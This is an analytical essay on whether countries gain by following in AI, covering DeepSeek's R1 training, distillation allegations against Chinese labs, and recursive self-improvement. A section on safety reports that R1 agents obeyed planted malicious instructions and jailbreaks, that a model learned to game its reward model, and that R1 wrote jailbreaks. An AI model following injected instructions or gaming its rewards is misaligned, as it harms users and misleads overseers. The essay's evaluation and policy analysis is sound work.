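If China copied every American advance exactly six months later, and American models gained 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, the gap would be 7 points. If the United States then doubled its pace, China's would double too. The lag would still be six months, but the gap would grow to 14 points. Anyone who mainly fears how capable Chinese models will become should therefore want America to slow down, while someone who mainly fears that they will match American models should want it to speed up.

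### The Comet and metal fatigue

A follower can also learn from the leader's accidents, as aircraft makers did from the de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner. The British airline BOAC began passenger flights with it in May 1952, more than six years before an American jet airliner entered service. On 10 January 1954, a Comet broke up near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. BOAC grounded its Comets, made some changes and resumed flights in March without knowing the cause. On 8 April, another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people.

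The Royal Navy recovered much of the Elba wreck from the seabed. Government engineers at Farnborough put a whole Comet cabin in a tank and pumped water in and out of the cabin to imitate the pressure changes of repeated flights. It burst after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights. The repeated strain had cracked the metal near the corners of the cabin's openings, where the stress was much higher than de Havilland had calculated. A public inquiry published the findings in early 1955, and every aircraft maker in the world could read them.

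De Havilland had to redesign the aircraft. Its Comet 4 began flying across the Atlantic in October 1958, only three weeks before Pan Am began flying the larger, faster Boeing 707. De Havilland built 114 Comets of all types, while Boeing built more than 800 of the 707.

The inquiry helped Boeing less than it might seem. Boeing had started on its own jet in 1952, spent about $16 million on a prototype and flown it by July 1954. It had also learned a lot from making jet bombers. Boeing could use the lesson of the Comet because it already knew how to build such an aircraft. A country that had simply waited would have had the report on metal fatigue but not the experience to apply it.

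### Thalidomide and the drug lag

With thalidomide, waiting benefited users, not manufacturers. The West German company Grünenthal began selling it as a sedative in October 1957, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. The drug caused severe malformations, often of the arms and legs, in about 10,000 babies worldwide before Grünenthal withdrew it in November 1961. Britain had not invented thalidomide, but a British company was selling it by 1958, and hundreds of the survivors were British.

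The American company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide in the United States in September 1960. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept asking for better evidence that it was safe. British reports of nerve damage made her more suspicious, and she still hadn't approved it when the news about the babies arrived. Some American babies were still harmed, because Richardson-Merrell had given the drug to more than a thousand doctors to try on patients. The FDA knew of 17 cases.

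In 1962 Congress began requiring companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. Critics soon complained of a "drug lag". The clinical pharmacologist William Wardell found that, of the drugs introduced between 1962 and 1971, nearly four times as many were available only in Britain as only in the United States. British doctors had propranolol, a heart drug, from the mid-1960s, but the FDA did not approve it for high blood pressure until 1976. Some Americans presumably died because they could not get it, though they cannot be identified individually, as thalidomide's victims can. But the United States also avoided practolol, a related drug that British doctors prescribed in the early 1970s until they found that it could damage patients' eyes.

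American caution produced all these results. Nobody at the FDA could tell in advance which foreign drugs would turn out like thalidomide and which like propranolol, so one has to judge a policy of waiting by its combined effect across all of them.

In both cases, the harm took years to understand. The inquiry explained the Comet crashes nearly three years after the plane entered service, and thalidomide was on sale for four years. China's best AI models are only about six months behind America's. If an AI system did harm as slowly as thalidomide, a follower six months behind would be using its own version long before anyone noticed. A follower can learn within six months that an approach works, but may need much longer to discover its faults.

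### Waiting to build and waiting to use

A country can wait to develop AI, wait to adopt it, or both. Waiting to develop it saves money, while waiting to adopt it means that the early accidents happen elsewhere. A country that developed no AI of its own but put every new American model straight into its hospitals would save a lot of money but get no protection from those accidents. Britain was in a similar position with thalidomide, which was developed in West Germany and prescribed in Britain before doctors knew it harmed unborn children.

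*The smart second mover*, a post by Saa-Requejo and a co-author on the blog Silicon Continent, comes close to this argument. It proposes that Europe stop trying to build frontier models and become very quick at using them. They think Europe is unlikely to catch up, because its energy costs two to three times as much as America's and its planning rules make it hard to build anything. They also doubt that the companies building the models will make most of the money. If several companies sell similar models, prices will keep falling, and the profits may go to the carmakers and drug companies that use AI best. They compare Europe with nineteenth-century Germany and America, which were large enough to do well from machines that Britain had invented.

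To speed up adoption, Saa-Requejo and his co-author would give tax breaks to firms that use AI, pool data from factories and hospitals, and drop the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover manufacturing and health care. They would also require companies that sell models in Europe to use standard interfaces so that customers could switch providers, much as an EU payments law made banks open their systems to other firms. The aim is to avoid what happened to European hotels, which pay a single booking platform fees of up to 30 percent.

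The proposal involves very little learning from other people's accidents. Regulators would review AI after companies start using it instead of approving it beforehand, so Europeans would discover its faults at about the same time as Americans.

The plan also assumes that Europe can keep buying American AI. Standard interfaces would help a German carmaker switch from one American supplier to another, but they wouldn't help if Washington cut foreigners off from all of them, as it did from Claude Fable 5. The carmaker could then fall back on an open-weight model, most likely a Chinese one. The authors worry instead about politics. They aren't sure that European leaders will admit the race to the frontier is lost, or stop regulating risks before they appear.

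China looks more like a country that follows on purpose. Drexel calls it an "aggressive fast follower". Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers want to use AI in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. The robot maker Unitree, for instance, says it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Chan also said that these policymakers are not aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

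Chinese developers also work hard to get more from fewer chips. Many of their models have a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only part of the model for each piece of text. The developers rely on *quantization* too, which stores a model's numbers less precisely so that the model takes up less memory and costs less to run.

It is hard to tell how much of this China chose. Chan attributes the effort to save chips largely to necessity, and DeepSeek and Alibaba do talk about reaching AGI. China is also spending heavily to stay close behind, rather than simply waiting. Some of that money goes to its own AI chips, which made up 41 percent of the Chinese market in 2025. Like the imitators Mansfield studied, China pays a large fraction of what the pioneer pays.

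Neither China nor the European proposal delays the use of AI, so neither gets much of the safety that followers are supposed to gain. They have a reason not to wait, since a country that puts off adopting AI goes without its benefits, as Americans went without propranolol for years. If a country puts off only development, it can use someone else's AI in the meantime and mainly loses control.

But a country can also adopt too early. Lieberman and Montgomery describe makers of chip-printing equipment who were first with a new generation and failed because other firms had not yet perfected the materials it needed. The Chinese hospitals that bought DeepSeek machines before having electronic records to connect them to were in a similar position, and would have lost little by waiting.

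A sensible follower would probably decide how long to wait separately for each use. It could immediately let office workers use a new model to summarise meetings, but keep the same model away from the power grid for several years, until other countries had found out how it fails there.

### What if everyone waits?

If every airline had waited to learn from another airline's jet crashes, nobody would have flown jets and there would have been no crashes to learn from. Supporters of following can reply that there is little danger of this in AI at present, because several American companies are competing to be first. Pioneers also have a financial reason to go first. Lieberman and Montgomery cite a study in which pioneers were more profitable than followers for the first 12 to 14 years, and less profitable after that.

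Letting others move first makes sense for Belgium or Japan, but not for the United States. If American companies stopped, the world would have to learn mainly from China, which has been learning from them. A leader can accept only a weaker version of the argument, in which it goes first but slowly, tries each system on a small number of users and publishes what goes wrong. Richardson-Merrell's thalidomide trial was a poor model for this because the company gave the drug to thousands of patients without insisting that doctors keep proper records.

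Distance may also give less protection than it did in the 1950s. The Comet's faults killed people on board, but an AI accident in one country could do damage in many others. Chan warns that an attacker could divide the work between American and Chinese models so that no single company noticed. He thinks the two governments should consider common safety rules for this reason, although he expects that to be difficult. The victims could include countries that didn't help build the models and had no say in how carefully they were tested.

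Going first would not prevent this. A country doesn't make its rival's model safer by building its own sooner, and Arbel and Tokson argue that a race makes both sides test less. Cybersecurity is an exception, because a country with a frontier model can use it to repair its own computer systems, and the harm from a follower's delay of a few months could outweigh the benefits.

The argument for following is weakest where a mistake would be permanent. Alexander thinks a race could matter if AI suddenly began to improve itself, because a country six months behind could find itself centuries behind overnight. But he believes the builders would then have no chance to correct one version before the next appeared, and would probably lose control of it. Being first would therefore be most valuable when hurrying was most dangerous. Arbel and Tokson call building superintelligence under those conditions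 "a race toward a brick wall".

That is a strong reply to people who want America to hurry, but it doesn't help a country that lets others go first, which would suffer the disaster along with them. Its best hope would be to persuade the leader to stop, but without frontier AI of its own, it might not have much influence. Alexander would prefer everyone to cooperate. Failing that, if some developers learned how to make such a system safe, he would want them to build it before the others.

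Much smaller mistakes can be permanent too. BOAC could ground its Comets and Grünenthal could take thalidomide off the market, but if an open-weight model turned out to be dangerous, its developer could not recall the copies people had already downloaded.

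## What a follower can copy from a leader

An open-weight model is the most complete thing a follower can get from a leader without stealing. Anyone who downloads one has the leader's finished work, which the developer can't recall. They can run it, adapt it or train it further, but they still can't make the next model.

Most spillover carries less than that. How much a follower gains depends on how the knowledge reaches it and on what it already has.

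### What each channel carries

The easiest thing to copy is the knowledge that something is possible, because a company can't sell a product without revealing that it can be made. A laboratory with ten promising ideas may have to divide its chips among them. If a competitor's product shows that one idea works, the laboratory can use all its chips on that one. It still doesn't know how the competitor did it, but its search is much shorter.

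A follower can copy methods from published papers, such as Google's 2017 paper on the transformer, but a copied method can fail because of one detail. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek compared two ways of training a model by trial and error. The older method did much worse when one setting was at 0.95, the default in most free software, but nearly caught up when DeepSeek changed it to 1.0. A follower that tried only the default might have abandoned a good method.

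Open weights carry finished abilities, usually without the training data, and distillation carries behaviour.

Employees who leave take with them knowledge that nobody wrote down, such as which experiments failed. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists new addresses for some of the people who made DeepSeek's R1 model, including three Chinese universities, a Shanghai high school and the Hong Kong office of Citadel Securities, an American trading firm. But the field moves so fast that much of what former employees know is probably out of date within a year or two.

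A follower can steal anything a leader stores on a computer. Stolen weights would immediately give the follower a closed frontier model, but it would need enough chips to run the model, and newer models would soon surpass the stolen one. Stolen training methods would be useful for longer because the follower could apply them to its own next model.

### How distillation works

A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability. (Strictly, it works with *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words.) Suppose the teacher's answer continues with "therefore", and the student gave that word a probability of 10 percent. Training adjusts the student's parameters to raise the probability. The usual measure of the student's error on a word to which it gave probability p is

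−ln(p)

The error is 2.3 when the student gives the teacher's next word a probability of 10 percent, and 0.7 when it gives 50 percent. After training on hundreds of thousands of the teacher's answers, the student writes much as the teacher does. If the answers include the teacher's reasoning steps, the student learns to reproduce those too.

DeepSeek measured how much this transfers. It used R1 to produce most of a set of 800,000 examples, and trained six smaller open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta on them. It also trained a 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model by trial and error, without a teacher. These are the shares of questions that each version answered correctly:

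| Test | Small model, trial and error only | Small model, distilled from R1 | R1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0% | 72.6% | 79.8% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% | 65.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% | 71.5% |

Training the small model by distillation instead of trial and error closed 78 percent of the gap to R1's score in mathematics, 66 percent in programming and 43 percent in science. Three-quarters of the training examples were mathematics or programming, and science questions depend more on knowing facts, which a small model has less room to store.

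The smallest student, with only 1.5 billion parameters, beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on AIME, 28.9 percent to 9.3, but lost on the science test, 33.8 to 49.9. So distillation can transfer a narrow skill very cheaply without transferring the rest of a large model's abilities.

All the student models scored below R1, their teacher. The gap may be smaller for a company whose own model is as large as the teacher. DeepSeek also expected trial-and-error training after distillation to improve its students substantially, but a company that wants to overtake its teacher has to do that training with its own chips and ideas.

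### From o1 to R1

The best-documented case of following in AI is DeepSeek's answer to o1, the model OpenAI released in September 2024. OpenAI published neither o1's reasoning nor its training recipe, so outsiders could only guess how it was trained (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*).

DeepSeek already had much of what it needed. Researchers had known since 2022 that models solve more problems when they write out the steps. Earlier in 2024, DeepSeek had published Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries a task many times and training favours the attempts that earn a reward. It also had a strong base model, V3, with 671 billion parameters.

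DeepSeek didn't know whether a model could learn to reason from rewards alone. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the steps from GRPO to R1, points out that the company's earlier work had relied on worked examples that took a long time to collect. DeepSeek dropped the examples for a trial version called R1-Zero.

R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each question. A program gave each answer a reward for being correct and another for following the required format. GRPO then compared each answer's reward, r, with those of the whole group:

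advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1 point, the rest earn 0, and all follow the format. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, they score the same and the model learns nothing from the question. Training therefore needs questions that are hard for the model but that it sometimes gets right.

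The older method needs a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict the rewards. GRPO doesn't need this second model, so it suits a company short of chips.

R1-Zero's score on AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. Its answers also grew much longer, although DeepSeek had not rewarded length. But they were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek started again from the base model with a few thousand readable examples, and the AIME score fell to 59.0 percent. Further training raised it to 79.8 percent in the finished R1.

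DeepSeek also tried methods that didn't work. When it used a neural network to rate how helpful the answers were, the model learned to exploit the network's flaws. The ratings kept rising while the model's programming got worse. For reasoning tasks, the company therefore kept to simple rules that a program could check. OpenAI researchers had described this problem years earlier, but OpenAI hadn't disclosed what kind of rewards it used for o1.

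By DeepSeek's figures, R1 matched o1 in mathematics, scoring 79.8 percent on AIME to o1's 79.2, and almost matched it in competitive programming. R1 did much worse on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, scoring 30 percent to o1's 47. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because, it says, o1 was hard to use from mainland China.

According to press reports from January 2025, OpenAI researchers thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek told the referees of its paper that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI. However, DeepSeek admits that the web pages used to train its base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

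If DeepSeek's dates are right, those answers can't have come from o1, because the base model's data end in July 2024, two months before o1's release. OpenAI also hid o1's full reasoning, which was the part most worth copying. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who refereed the paper, said he couldn't be completely sure, but that other laboratories' replications suggest the recipe works without OpenAI's examples. So the most important thing DeepSeek learned from o1 was probably that such a model could be built. Even that may have mattered less than it seems, since it isn't clear how much of the work DeepSeek had done before o1's release.

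### What $294,000 paid for

DeepSeek reported in September 2025 that R1 cost $294,000 to train. It used 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero and about 80 hours to train R1. Creating the training examples brought the total to 147,000 chip-hours, which DeepSeek priced at an assumed rent of $2 an hour.

CTV News compared this figure with a 2023 remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that training foundation models had cost "much more" than $100 million. But the two figures aren't comparable, because DeepSeek's covers only the last step, from V3's base model to R1. Scientific American puts the cost of the base model at about $6 million, so the last step was roughly 5 percent of the total.

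The $294,000 also leaves out salaries, pay for the people who rewrote and checked examples, and trial runs on a smaller model with different chips, and it has no line item for failed experiments. It is closer to what repeating R1 would cost someone who already has the base model and the training method than to what it cost to discover how to make R1.

Others soon repeated R1's training on a small scale. DeepSeek had released the model's weights and described its method, but kept the training data. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) surveys the replications of the next three months, including a 7-billion-parameter model from the phone maker Xiaomi and a 3-billion-parameter model by a single author. Most used the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO and rewarded correct answers, as DeepSeek had, and some started from DeepSeek's distilled models. The largest replication had 32 billion parameters,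 about a twentieth of R1's size. The method spread within weeks, but repeating it at R1's full size required far more compute.

American companies could also read R1's published method, so knowledge spilled over from the follower to the leader. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that R1 might have inspired almost all the reinforcement learning work on language models in 2025 up to September.

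### The allegations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of distilling its Claude models on an industrial scale. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | programming and the use of software tools |
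| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | programming, tool use, data analysis, computer vision |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading answers, avoiding censored topics |

According to Anthropic, MiniMax was still collecting answers when Anthropic released a new model, and redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours. If so, MiniMax put a high value on copying from the newest model.

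Anthropic bases its accusations on network addresses and account records, with confirmation from other companies in some cases. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff, and found that the timing of MiniMax's requests fitted that company's published product plans. This is the right kind of evidence, but Anthropic described the records without publishing them, so outsiders have to trust its attribution. Anthropic also competes with all three companies and wants tighter export controls on China.

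Anthropic cites a former ByteDance researcher who said that Chinese labs use distillation to avoid building their own supply of training data. It also cites an article in a state-owned Chinese publication that described distillation as a "back door" that the labs depend on.

Distilling a competitor's model is less clearly illegal. Fortune (2026) reported the accusation as one of violating corporate law, but in its own post Anthropic complained of breaches of its terms of service and regional restrictions. In May 2026 Anthropic asked for legislation to clarify that such distillation is illegal, which suggests that the law was uncertain. American companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, so the objection is only to distilling another company's model.

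DeepSeek's denial to the referees was about R1 and OpenAI. It came five months before Anthropic's accusation and doesn't answer it.

Anthropic says that the rapid progress of these companies depends "in significant part" on what they extracted from American models, but gives no number. Its counts of each company's exchanges with Claude don't settle the matter, because they don't explain which Chinese developers are best. DeepSeek made less than 1 percent of the exchanges, yet in April 2026 its V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model that CAISI had tested. MiniMax made about four-fifths of them, but the best Chinese models of 2026 came from other companies.

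DeepSeek needed 800,000 examples to make small models much better at reasoning, which gives a rough idea of scale. Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges are over four times as many, easily enough to teach a model particular skills. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are less than a fifth of the 800,000, though Anthropic could count only what it detected on its own service. Distillation probably helped Chinese models most in programming and tool use, where the companies concentrated their requests and where Kimi K3 came close to the American frontier.

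### What does not copy well

A country can't get compute from another country's papers or chatbots. Anthropic points out that distillation also needs compute, because the follower still has to train its own model on the answers from the leader's model.

Copying a method may also need more compute than it did in R1's time. The step from V3's base model to R1 was post-training, a stage that made up about 5 percent of the cost DeepSeek reported. SemiAnalysis projects that post-training now takes more than half of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute. A follower might therefore learn the leaders' latest post-training recipe and still lack the compute to use it.

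Know-how is slow to copy when nobody writes it down. DeepSeek's paper gives the setting that limits how far each step of training can change the model, and explains that too low a value hurts performance while too high a value makes training unstable. When a company publishes nothing, competitors have to use compute to find such settings themselves.

Customer data is also hard to copy. A company that distils a competitor's model gets answers only to the questions it thinks to ask. The model's owner can see what customers ask and where they give up, as far as its privacy rules allow. This advantage matters most for long practical tasks, which are hard to invent in a laboratory. DeepSeek reported that R1 was little better than V3 at software engineering, partly because each attempt took so long to check.

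### Is secrecy making it harder to follow?

Leading companies now explain much less about how they build their models. Marjanović and colleagues compared DeepSeek's R1 with reasoning models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found that only DeepSeek had disclosed the details of its training. Anthropic is also trying to make Claude's answers less useful for distillation without making them worse for customers. Anthropic thinks Chinese laboratories are becoming more secretive too and now prefer to keep their best models closed.

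If this secrecy were working, the American lead should have grown, but in late 2026 it was still close to its earlier average. Secrecy may make little difference, or it may slow Chinese companies down while distillation, smuggled chips and higher spending make up for it. The lag alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

The case of o1 suggests that keeping a method secret protects it only briefly. OpenAI didn't reveal how it built o1, yet DeepSeek had a comparable model, R1, four months later, which is shorter than the average lag. But the idea behind R1 was simple, and most of the parts were public. A method that combined several unusual steps would be much harder to guess from the finished product.

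A company can hide more by not selling the model. Competitors can't distil a model they can't use, and they may not even know what it can do. But the company then earns nothing from customers, and few developers could afford that for long.

### Do safety lessons travel as fast?

In a 2025 test by CAISI, DeepSeek's R1-0528 obeyed 94 percent of malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models, when the requests used a *jailbreak*, a wording that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models tested. CAISI also planted malicious instructions where AI agents would come across them. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents built on American frontier models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords.

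CAISI belongs to the US government, but DeepSeek's own tests gave a similar picture. They show the share of answers that were unsafe when testers asked harmful questions directly and when they added a jailbreak:

| Model | Asked directly | With a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| R1 alone | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| R1 with DeepSeek's filter | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| V3 alone | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% |
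| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |

The filter looks for risky words in a user's question, then has V3 check the conversation against a list of safety rules and decide whether to withdraw the answer. It runs on DeepSeek's servers and isn't part of R1's weights, so anyone who downloads R1 gets the unfiltered model, with its full reasoning ability but without this protection. The American results include whatever filters those companies use, so the fair comparison between services is with the filtered R1, which did well.

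Guo and colleagues rate R1's safety as moderate and comparable to GPT-4o's. That is about right for direct questions, but under a jailbreak R1 gave unsafe answers almost three times as often as GPT-4o.

R1 was also less safe than V3, which shares its base model. DeepSeek had matched much of o1's ability within months, but not its resistance to misuse. Marjanović and colleagues likewise found that R1 was more prone to harmful answers than V3, and that it could write jailbreaks that worked on other companies' models. The abilities a follower copies can therefore make a leader's models less safe.

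A newer comparison suggests that the problem has continued. Anthropic cites an independent assessment from April 2026 in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons far more often than American frontier models did. Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot, gives no figures.

DeepSeek published the filter's full instructions and advised anyone offering R1 to the public to build something similar. But a filter costs money to run and annoys customers. With it, R1 declined 27 percent of the direct questions in DeepSeek's test, up from 6 percent without it. Those problems fall on the developer, while most of the benefit goes to people who might otherwise have been victims of a crime.

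Safety lessons spread faster when they also make a model more capable. The warning about flawed judges is one example. A model that learns to get high scores from its judge without doing the task is both unsafe and less useful, so other developers had good reason to use rewards that a program could check. They have less reason to copy training that teaches a model to refuse to help a poisoner, because it doesn't raise the model's mathematics score.

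DeepSeek released R1 and its main training method in January 2025, but the version of the paper with detailed safety results came out in September, after referees had asked for more information. By then, people had downloaded the model 10.9 million times from Hugging Face.

### What would settle it

The best test would compare how long Chinese developers took to match different American capabilities. Some came from published methods, some from secret methods in products that anyone could use, and a few from models that almost nobody outside the company could use. If followers learn mainly from papers, the lag should be longest where the method was secret. If distillation matters more, the lag should be longest for the models that outsiders couldn't use. If followers mostly need to know that something is possible, the lag should be about the same for every capability the leader has announced.

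Claude Mythos Preview came close to being a natural experiment in whether followers can catch up to a model they can't use, because Anthropic announced it but let few people use it. However, Anthropic released the similar Claude Fable 5 to the public two months later, before any Chinese model had caught up, so a Chinese model that catches up later could have learned from Fable 5.

Chinese developers could measure the effect of distillation directly by training the same large model twice, once with answers from American models and once without. DeepSeek has published such a comparison for a small model, using its own R1 as the teacher, but a company accused of copying Claude has little reason to publish one that uses Claude.

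## Whether being first brings lasting power

A country that copies every advance six months late loses little if AI turns out like electricity, which made no country permanently dominant, but it could lose a great deal if the leader can use those six months to stop it from ever catching up. Much of the disagreement about letting others move first is about which of these is more likely.

### Three questions behind the choice of strategy

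In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an essay in Foreign Affairs, Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, a law student who used to build AI systems for the US government, argue that advice about AI rests on hidden assumptions. They ask three questions. Will progress lead to superintelligence, or level off for a long time? Can rivals copy breakthroughs quickly? And is China racing for the frontier, or concentrating on adoption and planning to imitate? Two answers to each question make eight possible worlds:

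| Superintelligence? | Copying | China | What the United States should mainly do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Hard | Racing | Race, perhaps with a government programme like the one that built the first atomic bombs |
| Yes | Hard | Not racing | Get there at a more measured pace, leaving time for safety |
| Yes | Easy | Racing | Race defensively, and protect the country against other people's AI |
| Yes | Easy | Not racing | Consider holding back, or use a short lead to build defences |
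| No | Hard | Racing | Keep investing in research, and push adoption at home and abroad |
| No | Hard | Not racing | Use a comfortable lead for safety and shared prosperity |
| No | Easy | Racing | Spread American systems abroad, and keep innovating for security |
| No | Easy | Not racing | Compete on adoption, as countries did with 5G phone networks |

Sullivan and Feldman find holding back most attractive if superintelligence is possible, copying is easy and China isn't racing. Their main reason is that building a superintelligence anyone can soon copy could also give it to rogue states and terrorists. Saving money has little to do with it. They still call holding back risky, because China might be racing in secret.

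They don't advise leaving the AI frontier to China in any of the eight worlds, partly because their definition of success includes American advantages over China. A country with different goals, such as Belgium, would reach different recommendations.

The answers can also affect one another. Sullivan and Feldman expect that China would start racing almost immediately if the United States reached superintelligence, so a world in which China isn't racing might not stay that way.

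China currently seems to be following the US closely rather than racing at full speed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) concludes that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that the American Enterprise Institute cited Alibaba's plan for superintelligence, with over $53 billion of investment, as evidence that China would not stop. But Alibaba's sum covers three years, and Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion on AI equipment and buildings in 2025, according to Brookings.

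Copying is fairly easy with models and hard with chips. Nobody knows whether superintelligence is coming. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 2,778 AI experts gave even odds that AI would be able to outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and estimates have since moved earlier.

### How a few months could become permanent

People who expect a permanent lead think AI could give its owner a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined this in 2014 as enough of an advantage to achieve "complete world domination" (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum 2025, *Against racing to AGI*). Transformer reports that the idea became popular in US policy circles after ChatGPT's release, along with the beliefs that AGI was close and would arrive suddenly.

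The usual route to such an advantage is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI does research that produces better AI, which does research even faster. This would make a lead of a fixed number of months more and more valuable.

Suppose a leader doubles its AI's capability, by some measure, in six months. The next doubling takes five months, and the ones after that take four, three, two and one. After 21 months the leader has doubled six times and has 64 times its original capability. A rival six months behind has doubled three times and has 8 times the original. The leader's capability has grown from twice its rival's after the first doubling to eight times its rival's.

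The rival is still only six months behind, though, and in another six months it will have everything the leader has now. For the lead to become permanent, the leader must use the time to stop its rival, perhaps by disabling its data centres or its weapons. So besides a fast feedback loop, the leader needs the means to stop other countries and a government willing to use them.

### Is AI speeding up AI research enough?

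*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains why a machine able to design better machines might not set off an intelligence explosion, although the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that it "unquestionably" would. New ideas usually get harder to find, so an explosion requires AI to speed up research by more than the difficulty grows.

They measure progress by *algorithmic efficiency*, meaning how little compute it takes to train a model to a given level. It has improved enormously. Between 2019 and 2026, the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, at predicting text fell 700-fold. In their basic model, this progress accelerates without any extra researchers or chips if

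s + r × k > 1

Each letter is an *elasticity*, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1 percent. The first, s, is the direct effect of existing efficiency on the speed of further improvement. The effect of more capable AI on that speed is r, and the effect of greater efficiency on AI's capability is k. If s is 0.4, r is 0.8 and k is 0.5, the total is 0.8, and growth gradually slows. If r rises to 1.5, the total is 1.15, and growth speeds up by itself. (These values are invented. In most industries that economists have studied, s alone is well below 1.)

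Cunningham and colleagues estimate from the available data that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest that the figure has been about 9 percent since coding agents launched. Because these gains compound, the gap widens over a year. At the frontier's recent pace of about 14 points a year, 9 percent per point multiplies research productivity by a little over three, while 15 percent multiplies it by seven.

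Cunningham and colleagues call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and engineers' reports are weak evidence about research as a whole. But the researchers find that the effect has been growing lately, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

An acceleration could also stall. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost $50 each, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting the cost of that process to $5 lowers the total from $100 to $55, and even making it free would only halve the total. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", with AI helping most where it is easy to check whether a change worked. AI might also become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at designing weapons or running factories.

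Shortages of compute could slow the process too. By one estimate, only about a tenth of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest went to experiments. If the compute available for experiments limits research, a thousand automated researchers may have to wait for chips. That would make an intelligence explosion less likely, but it would also favour the United States, which has far more chips than China.

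### Furman and Kahl on a race without a winner

The first company to build self-improving AI might not stay ahead, because competitors could build it too. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown*, an opinion article from autumn 2026, predicts that the first company might lead for a month or two before others caught up or overtook it. Even a lead that short could bring lasting power if the company or its government used it to do something irreversible.

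Jason Furman told the Harvard Gazette that he doesn't think the AI race has a finish line. He says the AI companies' valuations and spending would make sense in a market where one company takes nearly everything, as Google did in search. But AI models lack the network effects of social media, since someone who uses Claude loses nothing when a friend uses ChatGPT. Furman expects the economic benefits to depend much more on how people use AI at work than on which country reached the frontier first.

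Furman makes an exception for cybersecurity and military espionage, where a country's ability matters only in comparison with its rival's and "the second best just may not work". This exception is large because most people who want America to stay first argue from national security. Furman calls the claim that America can't slow down because of China partly sincere and partly a convenient excuse for companies that don't want to slow down anyway. He also thinks so much knowledge spills over that a country can protect only a small edge, if any.

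Colin Kahl objects that AI involves several contests, and that winning one doesn't win the others. Kahl and Mitre count at least five in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*. These include building the best models, using AI in the armed forces, using it across the economy, and supplying the technology that other countries build on. Kahl therefore expects leadership to split between the United States and China.

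Kahl's description of separate contests fits 2026 well. But people who believe in a decisive strategic advantage expect superintelligence to merge those contests into one, since an AI that far surpassed human engineers could presumably design better robots, factories and weapons. Kahl's argument is therefore strong if AI progress levels off and much weaker if it doesn't. Segal also argues that AI's effect on world politics depends on whether progress levels off.

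### Why companies change places and countries don't

First place on Epoch AI's index changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, which is good evidence that no company has yet made a lead last. If the feedback loop were already strong, the first company to benefit from it should have taken a lasting lead, unless it was withholding its best models.

The changes in first place are poor evidence about countries, because an American company held it throughout. The leading American companies are only weeks apart, so almost any major release can put a new one in front. The best Chinese model is months behind, and its developer would have to close that gap to take first place even once.

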